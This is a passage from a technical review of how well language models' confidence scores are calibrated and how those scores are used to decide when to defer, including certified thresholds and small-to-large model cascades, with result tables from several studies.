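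*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* shows that a large drop in ECE can have little effect on deferral. Platt scaling cut the average ECE in 16 African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions that the models could answer without exceeding their English error rate stayed at about 7.5%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised that share to 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each accounted for about half of the gap between 7.5% and 100%.

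The proof does not cover two common methods. One is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases and can map different confidences to the same value. A threshold can no longer separate answers with those confidences, so some points on the risk–coverage curve disappear.

Temperature scaling keeps questions in the same order of confidence when it acts on a single stated confidence, but it can reorder them when it acts on token or class probabilities. Suppose the top option on one question has one serious alternative, whose raw score is 2 lower, and the top option on another question has two, each 3 lower. At temperature 1, the top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.91. At temperature 2, they are 0.73 and 0.69, so the order reverses. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that such changes can improve deferral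 slightly but cannot make a poor confidence signal good.

### The eleven models

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) measured both calibration and deferral in eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA and stated a whole-number confidence, which Shen divided by 100. Shen used 200 questions from each dataset to fit the recalibration and choose thresholds, and tested on the remaining 1,271 ARC and 617 TruthfulQA questions.

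The TruthfulQA file listed the correct option first on all 817 questions, so a model that always answered "A" would have scored perfectly. Shen shuffled the options before testing, which lowered the score for always answering "A" to 24.8%.

The study compares the raw confidences with Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a stated confidence p, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant T, while Platt scaling rescales them and adds a constant. In the table, an asterisk marks each model and dataset pair whose best temperature was 100, the highest value allowed. The last column gives the share of test questions the model answered under a certificate limiting its error rate to 20%, and a dash means no threshold qualified.

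| Model | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Raw ECE | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic | ECE, temperature | Certified coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ARC | 33.7 | 0.522 | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.168* | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ARC | 66.5 | 0.492 | 0.210 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.139 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ARC | 75.0 | 0.554 | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | 87.9 | 0.579 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.038 | 93.3 |
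| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC | 91.8 | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 99.8 |
| Llama3.2-1B | ARC | 26.4 | 0.531 | 0.546 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.240* | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | ARC | 63.5 | 0.533 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.110 | – |
| Llama3.1-8B | ARC | 75.8 | 0.538 | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.114 | – |
| Gemma3-1B | ARC | 25.5 | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.262* | – |
| Gemma3-4B | ARC | 72.6 | 0.544 | 0.224 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.038 | – |
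| Gemma3-12B | ARC | 89.2 | 0.509 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.050 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | TruthfulQA | 22.4 | 0.477 | 0.631 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.283* | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 42.9 | 0.495 | 0.412 | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.101* | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TruthfulQA | 59.0 | 0.537 | 0.389 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.052 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 69.2 | 0.581 | 0.211 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.080 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 78.5 | 0.629 | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.119 | 43.6 |
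| Llama3.2-1B | TruthfulQA | 24.8 | 0.503 | 0.539 | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.254* | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 41.6 | 0.468 | 0.425 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.089* | – |
| Llama3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 50.7 | 0.519 | 0.401 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.055 | – |
| Gemma3-1B | TruthfulQA | 23.7 | 0.489 | 0.675 | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.278* | – |
| Gemma3-4B | TruthfulQA | 41.2 | 0.527 | 0.541 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.104 | – |
| Gemma3-12B | TruthfulQA | 67.1 | 0.640 | 0.262 | 0.085 | 0.028 | 0.066 | – |

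The models' stated confidence was high regardless of their ability, with a median between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both datasets. Larger models had a lower raw ECE mainly because their accuracy was closer to this nearly fixed level of confidence.

Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 pairs. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, which was already well calibrated. After scaling, four models had an ECE between 0.022 and 0.030 on ARC, although their accuracies ranged from 25.5% to 87.9%. Only the most accurate of the four, Qwen2.5-7B, received a certificate.

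Qwen2.5-0.5B on ARC closely resembles the constant report in the example. After Platt scaling, its ECE was 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.522, barely better than chance. A perfectly calibrated confidence that varies at all has an AUROC above 0.5, so a model with low ECE and an AUROC this close to chance must give nearly the same confidence to every answer. Here that confidence is about 0.34, the model's accuracy, so a user with c = 0.2 would defer almost every question. Qwen2.5-14B had a slightly higher ECE of 0.033 on the same questions but could answer nearly all of them.

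### The limit of temperature scaling

Temperature scaling failed on the weakest models because it cannot move a confidence from above one half to below it. A confidence above one half has positive log-odds, and dividing a positive number by the temperature T leaves it positive. If all of a model's confidences start above one half, their average therefore stays above one half at any temperature, even if the model is right less than half the time. ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so for such a model it always exceeds 0.5 minus the accuracy.

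For Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, the limit is 0.5 − 0.224 = 0.276, and the best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283. In the published figures, five of the eight marked pairs came within one percentage point of the limit, not all eight as Shen reports. The other three were 1.5 to 3.0 points above it, possibly because a stated confidence of 100% can remain noticeably above 0.5 even at T = 100.

Platt scaling avoids the limit because its added constant can move every confidence below one half. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, it cut ECE to 0.030, while temperature scaling reached only 0.262. Both methods left the AUROC at 0.516.

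Shen prefers Platt scaling to isotonic regression, although isotonic regression often had the lower ECE. Platt scaling kept every distinct confidence level, while isotonic regression merged many of them, reducing the average number from 20.2 to 5.3 and sometimes leaving only one. Merging leaves few possible thresholds for deferral, and when only one level remains, no threshold can separate the model's answers.

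### What the certificates require

An observed error rate can be low by luck, especially with only 200 questions. Shen therefore used a Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives an upper limit on the true error rate from the number of answers above a threshold and the number of errors among them. The limit holds with 95% probability if future questions come from the same distribution. Because the procedure tries many thresholds, it divides the remaining 5% chance of failure equally among them. It then selects the lowest threshold whose limit is within the error budget.

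With 20 candidate thresholds, a system that answers all 200 calibration questions can be certified for a 20% error rate only if it makes at most 24 errors (12%), and for a 10% rate only if it makes at most 8 (4%).

Only three of the 22 pairs received a certificate at 20%, and none did at 10%. Qwen2.5-14B answered 99.8% of the ARC questions with an 8.1% error rate, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 93.3% with a 10.8% error rate. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B answered 43.6% with a 14.2% error rate.

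Deferral contributed little to the two ARC certificates. Without it, the error rates would have been 8.2% and 12.1%, well within the budget. Only the TruthfulQA certificate depended much on the confidence, since the model's error rate over all questions was 21.5%.

Accuracy, discrimination and sample size all affect which models receive a certificate. Even with a perfect ranking, a model with overall accuracy ā can answer at most a share ā/0.8 of the questions at a 20% error rate. This limit is 42% for Qwen2.5-0.5B on ARC and 98% for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA. Gemma3-12B had a slightly higher AUROC than Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA (0.640 against 0.629) but received no certificate, most likely because its accuracy was 11 points lower.

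Discrimination determines how close a model can come to the coverage that a perfect ranking would allow. Llama3.1-8B was right on 75.8% of the ARC questions, so a perfect ranking could have cut its error rate on the questions it answered to 20% by deferring only about 5% of the total. With an AUROC of 0.538, it received no certificate at any coverage.

A safe model can fail to receive a certificate if the test has too few labelled examples. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, so it would have met the 20% error budget without deferring, but it received no certificate. With an AUROC of 0.509, it could not usefully remove errors by deferring, and the 200 calibration questions evidently left too little margin. Qwen2.5-14B had a true error rate on ARC of around 8%, and certifying that it was below 10% would have taken roughly 2,000 labelled questions.

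Limiting the average error rate also gives a different threshold from Chow's rule. The certified threshold for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA was 0.702, so the least certain answers it gave had about a 30% chance of being wrong, although the average error rate was below 20%. A user who wants each answer to be worth giving at c = 0.2 would still need a threshold of 0.8.

These results concern stated confidence, which may be a poor signal even when a better one is available. In the TriviaQA tests by Estienne and colleagues, for example, token probabilities ranked Qwen3.5 9B's answers much better than its stated confidence did. All eleven models are weak by late 2026 standards, and larger models may discriminate better. Rewording the prompt for three of the eleven left AUROC between 0.54 and 0.58 on TruthfulQA, so the wording probably does not explain the weak ranking.

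### Moving a threshold to another task

Shen also selected the lowest threshold that kept the error rate of each of five models at or below 20% on ARC, then applied that threshold to TruthfulQA. The temperature-scaled versions used a separate temperature for each dataset.

| Model | Coverage, raw (%) | Error rate, raw (%) | Coverage, temperature-scaled (%) | Error rate, temperature-scaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
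| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8 | 30.8 | 100.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8 | 21.3 | 100.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 49.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4 | 50.6 | 0 | – |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4 | 32.6 | 34.8 | 20.9 |

No model that answered any questions stayed within the budget. Calibrating to the new task helped Gemma3-12B, whose confidence ranked TruthfulQA answers fairly well, but Llama3.1-8B still answered nearly every question and was wrong half the time.

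The best temperature also depended on the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 pairs in which temperature scaling did not hit its limit, the average ECE was 0.157 with one shared temperature, 0.155 with one per dataset, and 0.072 with one for each combination of model and dataset. A developer therefore needs labelled examples from each model on each task.

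### The gap to ideal deferral

Rabanser and Papernot compare a model with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy, ā, but ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. The ideal model's accuracy is 100% until its coverage reaches ā. Above that point its accepted answers include errors, and its accuracy is ā divided by coverage. The selective classification gap is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage.

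They prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise is the error that remains on the accepted questions even for the best possible classifier, for example because a question is ambiguous.
- Approximation error arises when the model is too limited to learn the best answers.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong questions, compared with accepting those with the highest η.
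- Statistical error comes from estimating accuracy and thresholds on a finite sample.
- The last term covers imperfect training and differences between training and test data.

The terms are upper limits and can overlap. In the opening example, suppose nobody could answer the questions more accurately. At 50% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the constant report's is 70%, a gap of 30 points. Ranking error accounts for 20 points, because accepting the easy half would give 90%. Bayes noise on the accepted questions is 30 points, so the two terms add up to 50, which is more than the gap. The breakdown helps to locate a problem, but it does not divide the gap into exact shares.

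Recalibrating confidence scores with a strictly increasing function cannot reduce the ranking term, because it leaves the answers in the same order. In tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks, which can reorder the answers, reduced the gap most.

A smaller set of tests with Gemma 3 gave similar results. Moving from 4 to 12 billion parameters reduced the average gap over all coverages from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU. For the smaller model, temperature scaling lowered ECE without closing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both. The average gap on MMLU was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 for the noisiest, although questions on which people and models disagree may be difficult as well as ambiguous.

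New information about an answer can also improve its ranking. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) combined an entropy score with a probe that predicts whether the answer is correct. Across three question sets and four model families, the combination generally improved both calibration and the risk–coverage trade-off.

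Multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups as well as overall, would capture much of what ECE misses. The constant report fails this test because it gives 0.7 to both an easy group with 90% accuracy and a hard group with 50%. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues that links strong multicalibration to predicting one's own errors. If no second model can predict the errors better than the confidence does, little ranking error remains. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tried a simple version of multicalibration that recalibrates each region of the data separately. It improved decisions more than ordinary recalibration but less than fine-tuning.

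### When the model with the higher ECE defers better

ECE and deferral can rank models in opposite orders, as they did for the *Chinese Decision* models, where the largest model performed best on deferral. The developers tested the models on more than 300,000 multiple-choice decisions in general knowledge, medicine, law and finance. Every figure except the Brier score is a percentage.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE, all decisions | Average ECE in medicine, law and finance | Brier score | AURC | AURC minus ideal | Accuracy at 80% coverage |
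|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 83.1 | 0.27 | 2.54 | 0.224 | 3.40 | 1.89 | 92.5 |
| 2 billion | 84.1 | 0.64 | 1.92 | 0.213 | 3.08 | 1.75 | 93.2 |
| 4 billion | 86.0 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.191 | 2.52 | 1.48 | 94.7 |

The largest model has nearly four times the overall ECE of the smallest, but it defers better at every coverage reported. This advantage remains after subtracting the area for an ideal ranking, so it is not due only to accuracy. The calibration errors are also too small to matter much. By the bound above, an ECE of 1% can add only about 0.01 to the cost per question, apart from any error hidden by binning.

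Much of the reversal comes from pooling the domains. After temperature scaling, the smallest model was 1.4 points overconfident on general questions but underconfident by 1.1 points in medicine and 2.0 points in finance, and these errors cancelled within the shared bins. Before temperature scaling, overall ECE did not rise steadily with size, and in a second set of models also trained to extract text, it fell from 0.43% to 0.14% as size increased.

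The same conflict can arise within one model. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied classifiers that detect 25 medical conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays. One classifier had an overall ECE of only 2.08%, although it was badly miscalibrated for individual conditions. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the ECE to 4.88%, but it also raised the average AUROC for detecting conditions from 0.705 to 0.764, measured as the system deferred its most uncertain cases. A developer who chose by ECE would have rejected the better system. However, these were not language models, and results varied widely between conditions.

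### Calibration among the answered questions

If a model is perfectly calibrated and the deferral rule depends only on the model's confidence p, the accepted answers are calibrated too. The rule accepts either all answers with a given confidence or none of them, so it does not change the accuracy at any accepted confidence level.

A model's calibration error can be concentrated in the questions it answers instead of deferring. The calibration error on those answers can be as high as the overall calibration error divided by coverage, the fraction of questions the model answers. A model with an unbinned ECE of 0.02 that answers 20% of questions could therefore have a calibration error of 0.10 on those answers.

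A deferral rule that uses other information can also make the model miscalibrated on the questions it answers, even as it improves the decisions. Suppose a separate signal identifies the easy half of the questions in the opening example, but the model still reports 0.7 for all of them. Answering only the easy half lowers the loss to 0.15, but the user sees a confidence of 0.7 on answers that are right 90% of the time.

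In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) call the accepted answers selectively calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy. They trained a separate network to reject cases in which the confidence was unreliable. The method is meant for uses such as lung cancer screening, where a doctor needs to know whether a patient's risk is 30% or 1%, even though "no cancer" is the more likely outcome in both cases.

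Aiming for calibration can conflict with reducing errors. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, give the example of answers that all have a stated confidence of 0.7, some of which are right 99% of the time and others 70%. To be well calibrated, a system should keep the 70% group, whose accuracy matches the stated confidence, but to defer well it should keep the 99% group.

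### Reasons to calibrate anyway

Calibration lets users set thresholds from their own costs. If the cost of deferral, c, falls from 0.2 to 0.1, they can raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 without new labelled data. By contrast, the threshold of 0.9 that corrected the overconfident report was right for only one range of costs.

Calibrated confidence also predicts the error rate. If the accepted answers have an average confidence of 0.93, about 7% of them should be wrong. An operator can estimate this rate before anyone marks the answers, provided the new questions resemble those used for calibration.

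Tuning a threshold directly can give the same decision as recalibration when the cost is fixed. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, when accuracy never falls as confidence rises, moving the threshold removes all the loss from miscalibration. If accuracy sometimes falls as confidence rises, a single threshold may not be enough, but recalibration still works.

The threshold can allow for any calibration error that remains. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) uses only the losses from errors and deferrals and the size of the calibration error to derive the threshold that minimizes the worst possible loss. Suppose c = 0.05, and accuracy may differ from the stated confidence by up to 0.08. At a confidence of 0.96, just above the usual threshold of 0.95, the true chance of being right could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1. The expected loss from answering could be as much as 0.07 higher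 than from deferring, while the expected loss from deferring could be at most 0.05 higher than from answering. The cautious choice is therefore to defer, and the threshold should rise to 0.98.

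## Cascades of a small and a large model

Most cascades use only the small model's confidence to decide which questions go to the large model. That confidence does not measure how much better the large model would do, so the cascade can send it the wrong questions even if the confidence is perfectly calibrated and ranks the small model's answers as well as possible.

### The best rule for two models

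The rule for deferring to an expert at a price also applies to a cascade, with the large model as the expert. The small model should defer only when

a − η > c₀.

The cascade calls the large model when a − η > c₀, where η and a are the probabilities that the small and the large model are right, and c₀ is the cost of the call. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) that no other rule has a lower expected cost. A wrong decision about whether to call the large model adds |a − η − c₀| to the expected cost of that question.

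Suppose a cascade receives 100 questions of three kinds.

| Kind | Questions | Small model right | Large model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hard | 20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The small model alone gets 57 + 10 + 12 = 79 questions right, and the large model alone gets 57 + 10 + 19 = 86. The budget allows 20 calls to the large model. The small model's confidence is exactly η, so it is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC of 0.80 is the highest that any ranking of these three kinds of question can give.

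The small model's 20 least confident answers are to the ambiguous questions, which the large model also gets right only half the time. Deferring them leaves accuracy at 79%, slightly worse than the 80.4% expected from deferring 20 questions at random. Deferring the 20 hard questions instead gives 86%, the same as sending every question to the large model.

A larger budget of 40 calls hides the problem, because deferring by confidence then also reaches 86% accuracy, even though half the calls are wasted. If each call costs c₀ = 0.05, the average cost per question is 0.16 with the best confidence threshold and 0.15 with the best rule, compared with 0.21 for never deferring and 0.19 for always deferring.

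### When confidence puts questions in the right order

Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that thresholding η is as good as the best rule at every deferral rate if η and η − a sort the questions in the same order. The simplest case is a large model that is equally likely to be right on every question. Its accuracy can also vary, as long as its advantage over the small model shrinks as the small model's confidence rises. The example breaks this condition because the small model is more confident on the hard questions than on the ambiguous ones, but the large model helps only on the hard ones.

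Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of failure with image classifiers. In one test, the larger network was a specialist, trained on all of ImageNet's dog pictures but only 2% or 4% of its other pictures. Deferring whenever the small network's confidence fell below a threshold sent the large network pictures of other things, which it often got wrong. Comparing the two networks' confidence worked much better, but that requires running the large network on every image, which a cascade is meant to avoid.

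In another test, they gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Neither network could learn these classes, so deferring such images wasted calls, as with the ambiguous questions above. In the last failure, both networks trained on few examples of some classes but were tested on all classes equally often. The larger network did better on the rare classes, but the small network's confidence did not reflect this advantage.

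They studied a learned rule as a remedy. A very small network takes all of the small model's class probabilities and predicts the large model's correctness minus the small model's, which is 1, 0 or −1 on each training example. The expected value of this difference is a − η, the quantity the best rule uses. Learned rules beat confidence in all three settings but gained little when the large network was a good generalist and the data were clean.

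A learned rule also can improve on confidence only if the small model's output helps predict the large model's errors. Otherwise, the rule treats those errors as equally likely everywhere, which is the same as using confidence. A learned rule can also overfit. When the specialist was trained on 8% of the non-dog images, one learned rule did well on its training data but failed to generalize, although its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

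### One confidence score, two AUROCs

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for how much a confidence score gains over random deferral. For two models with accuracies ā_S (small) and ā_L (large), the gain in accuracy, averaged over all deferral rates, is

ā_S(1 − ā_S)(AUROC_S − ½) − ā_L(1 − ā_L)(AUROC_L − ½).

AUROC_S measures how well the small model's confidence separates that model's right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC_L measures how well the same confidence separates the large model's. In the example, both AUROCs are 0.80, and the gain is 0.050 − 0.036 = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. The best rule gains 2.8 points, so perfectly calibrated confidence achieves half of the possible gain.

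A score that mostly reflects how hard a question is for any model raises both terms. Bouchard tested this with simulated scores, all with an AUROC of 0.90 for the current model's own answers. On the MATH benchmark, the average gain at the first stage of the cascade was 3.9 points when the score reflected only that model's correctness. When the score reflected shared difficulty as much as possible, the gain was −1.1 points, which is worse than deferring at random despite the score's excellent discrimination.

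### Length bias in generated text

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, showed that the two usual ways of combining token probabilities are biased by length.

Multiplying the token probabilities penalizes long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 50-token answer 0.08, so a threshold on the product defers the longer one even if it is just as good. Averaging the log-probabilities instead tends to overcorrect and defer short answers. One likely reason is that, in French-to-English translation, token probabilities were higher on average later in the text, which favours long outputs. Length does carry some information, since the longest translations often repeated themselves and were worth deferring.

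Gupta and colleagues instead used quantiles of the token probabilities. The lowest quantile shows when the model was unsure of a single word, which an average would hide. No quantile worked best everywhere, so they trained a small network on many quantiles, together with the sum and the average. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the network learned to predict whether the large model would be right and the small one wrong. This target ignores cases where deferring replaces a right answer with a wrong one, whereas the best rule would subtract their probability.

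The table shows results for cascades from FLAN-T5 Base to FLAN-T5 Large. Each figure is the percentage change, relative to random deferral, in the area under the curve of quality against deferral rate.

| Task | Sum | Average | Lowest token | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule | Learned rule with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (logical inference) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 | +12.2 |
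| TriviaQA | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 | +19.6 |
| TyDiQA (Swahili questions) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 | +5.0 |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +2.9 |

Deferring by the product of the probabilities was much worse than chance on TriviaQA, but it was the best method on the Swahili questions. The learned rule was best or tied for best among the methods without embeddings on 10 of 17 datasets, and usually close behind on the others. The method in the last column also uses internal representations from both models, including the first decoder layer of the large one, so each decision requires running part of the large model. Gupta and colleagues used models that are very weak by current standards. The Base and Large versions answered about 6% to 12% of the TriviaQA questions correctly.

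### Calibrating both models

As with a single model, recalibrating the small model cannot improve a cascade at a given deferral rate if the ranking of its answers by confidence stays the same. Calibrating both models is more useful because it makes their confidences comparable.

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, use this to estimate the large model's advantage without calling it on new questions. They run both models on a validation set, calibrate each, and sort the questions into bins by the small model's confidence. In each bin, they subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's. The small model then answers new questions that fall in the bins with the smallest difference, and the rest go to the large model.

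In the opening example, the advantage is 0 at confidence 0.5 and 0.35 at confidence 0.6, so this rule would keep the ambiguous questions, defer the hard ones and reach 86% with 20 calls. It would fail if the small model had the same confidence on both kinds of question, because no rule based only on confidence could then distinguish them.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on five sets of language tasks, with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Calibrated routing beat the uncalibrated version on all five, and it beat a router trained on human preferences. Averaged over all budgets, it recovered 70% of the accuracy gap between the two models on MMLU and 75% on GSM8K, where random routing would recover 50%. These gains did not require very good calibration. In a separate check, the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.183 to 0.090, which is still high.

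The method needs labelled validation data to calibrate the models, and the same labels could be used to measure each model's accuracy in every bin directly. Hao and colleagues do not report whether averaging confidence works better than counting correct answers.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, calibrate each model separately and use the large model's overall accuracy as the single threshold. They prove that the extra cost, compared with the best use of the small model's confidence, is at most the small model's calibration error plus the average variation in the cost of deferring. In the example, with c₀ = 0.05 and the average cost of deferring as the reference, the calibration error is 0 and the variation is 0.144, so the bound is 0.144. The actual extra cost is 0.01, which shows that the bound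 can be very loose, but it correctly identifies the part of the extra cost that calibration cannot remove.

On six multiple-choice tests, their cascade from Ministral-3-8B to Gemma-4-26B averaged 70.4% accuracy, against 69.1% for Gemma alone, and avoided about 47% of the calls to Gemma. Calibration explains at most part of these results, because the method can also combine both models' outputs on deferred questions. A plain cascade using the uncalibrated gap between the small model's top two options averaged 69.7% with almost the same compute.

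### Longer cascades

Developers can place more models between the smallest and the largest. Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight language models, choosing the best sequences and thresholds on half the questions of each of five benchmarks and testing them on the other half. Two-model cascades raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the improvement in the rest was at most 0.43 percentage points.

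Some of this is overfitting, since a longer cascade has more settings to choose. But even when Bouchard selected and tested cascades on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks. The results with simulated scores suggest that the confidence signal is the main limit. When those scores had an AUROC of 0.90 and no component of shared difficulty, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four benchmarks, but the gains disappeared once the component was included. The first model's real scores had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.80.

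Intermediate models can save more computation when they differ widely in how much they use. In an ImageNet test by Zhang and colleagues, going from two models to four cut the average computation from 28.9 to 17.7 units and lowered accuracy only from 86.2% to 86.1%. Adding a fifth, sixth and seventh model increased the computation again.

### Conformal cascades

Some developers want a limit on errors rather than the lowest average cost. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α.

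Each model answers a question 16 times, and an option's score is the share of samples in which it appears. On labelled questions, the method finds a threshold that the right answer's score reaches in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases. For a new question, it forms a set of all options whose scores reach this threshold. The cascade returns the answer if the set has one option and defers otherwise. Suppose the 16 samples split 10, 4, 1 and 1 over four options. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first option qualifies, so the cascade returns it. With a threshold of 0.2, the second option also qualifies, so the question goes to the large model.

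With K models, the probability that the cascade settles on a single option and is wrong is at most Kα, provided that new questions resemble the labelled ones. For two models and α = 0.05, this is 10%. The limit is a share of all questions, not just those the cascade settles, so if it settled only 20% of them, half of those answers could be wrong. If even the large model's set has several options, the cascade returns the most frequent one, and the guarantee does not cover that answer.

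The method can stop working on hard questions. If the right answer appears in none of the 16 samples for more than a fraction α of the labelled questions, the required share falls to zero and every option qualifies. This evidently happened to the small Llama model on MMLU-Pro at α = 0.10, where its median set contained all ten options and it deferred every question. At the relative prices Dou and colleagues assumed, the small model must answer at least 37% of questions without deferring for the cascade to be cheaper than using the large model alone.

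The conformal cascade was more accurate than the best simple rule in 49 of 72 combinations of model family and benchmark, tied in 6 and was less accurate in 17. Dou and colleagues chose the settings of both methods on the test questions, so these figures show what each could reach with ideal tuning. The deferral rule still depends only on the small model's answers, so when its sampled answers to an ambiguous question disagree, the cascade defers whether or not the large model is any better.

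### When plain confidence is enough

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades on the practical task of judging whether high-school students had shown understanding in conversations about mathematics with an AI. Three experts marked each of 2,100 decisions. Each judgment from a small model included a stated confidence. Kappa (κ) measures how far agreement with the experts' majority exceeds chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

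| Small model → large model | AUROC | ECE | Deferred | κ, small | κ, cascade | κ, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 0.042 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano → GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 0.073 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 0.097 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal determined the outcome. The first two cascades were statistically indistinguishable from their large models, while the Gemini cascade was clearly worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash-Lite's stated confidence took only three different values, so there were few thresholds to choose from, and none brought the cascade within 0.02 of the large model.

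The contrast is smaller than this suggests. The Gemini cascade closed 61% of the gap between its two models, and the Claude cascade closed 53%. The Claude cascade's shortfall of 0.017 is not much smaller than Gemini's 0.026. Burleigh attributes GPT-5.4 nano's many deferrals to underconfidence, but a threshold chosen from the results already corrects for that. The larger gap between the two GPT models and the weaker ranking are more likely causes.

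Ambiguity limited the gains here too. Claude Haiku's average confidence was 0.91 when the three experts agreed and 0.83 when they disagreed. On the decisions Haiku deferred, Claude Opus reached a kappa of only 0.47, which was better than Haiku's 0.21 but far below Opus's overall kappa.

Deferring to a larger model does not help if that model is worse at the task, even when the confidence signal is good. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to read clinical trial reports and judge whether an outcome significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not differ. In a preregistered evaluation, a version trained on all the available articles had an ECE of only 0.012. Its macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the result over the three classes, was 0.94.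 The larger Gemma 4 31B, which was not trained on the task, scored 0.86.

Passing the small model's least confident answers to Gemma lowered the estimated accuracy at every deferral rate tested, though Li gives no interval for the difference. The released version, trained on fewer articles, therefore never defers to Gemma. Its confidence is still useful for choosing which answers a person should check. About a quarter of the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence are wrong, compared with 2.6% of the rest.

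Learned rules have had only a small advantage for general-purpose models. Bouchard compared five scores computed from token probabilities with rules trained to predict either the current model's correctness or the benefit of deferring. For each group, the table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, of a two-model cascade over the best single model for the same budget.

| Benchmark | Token probabilities | Trained on correctness | Trained on benefit |
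|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| TriviaQA | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| MATH | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA | 8.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
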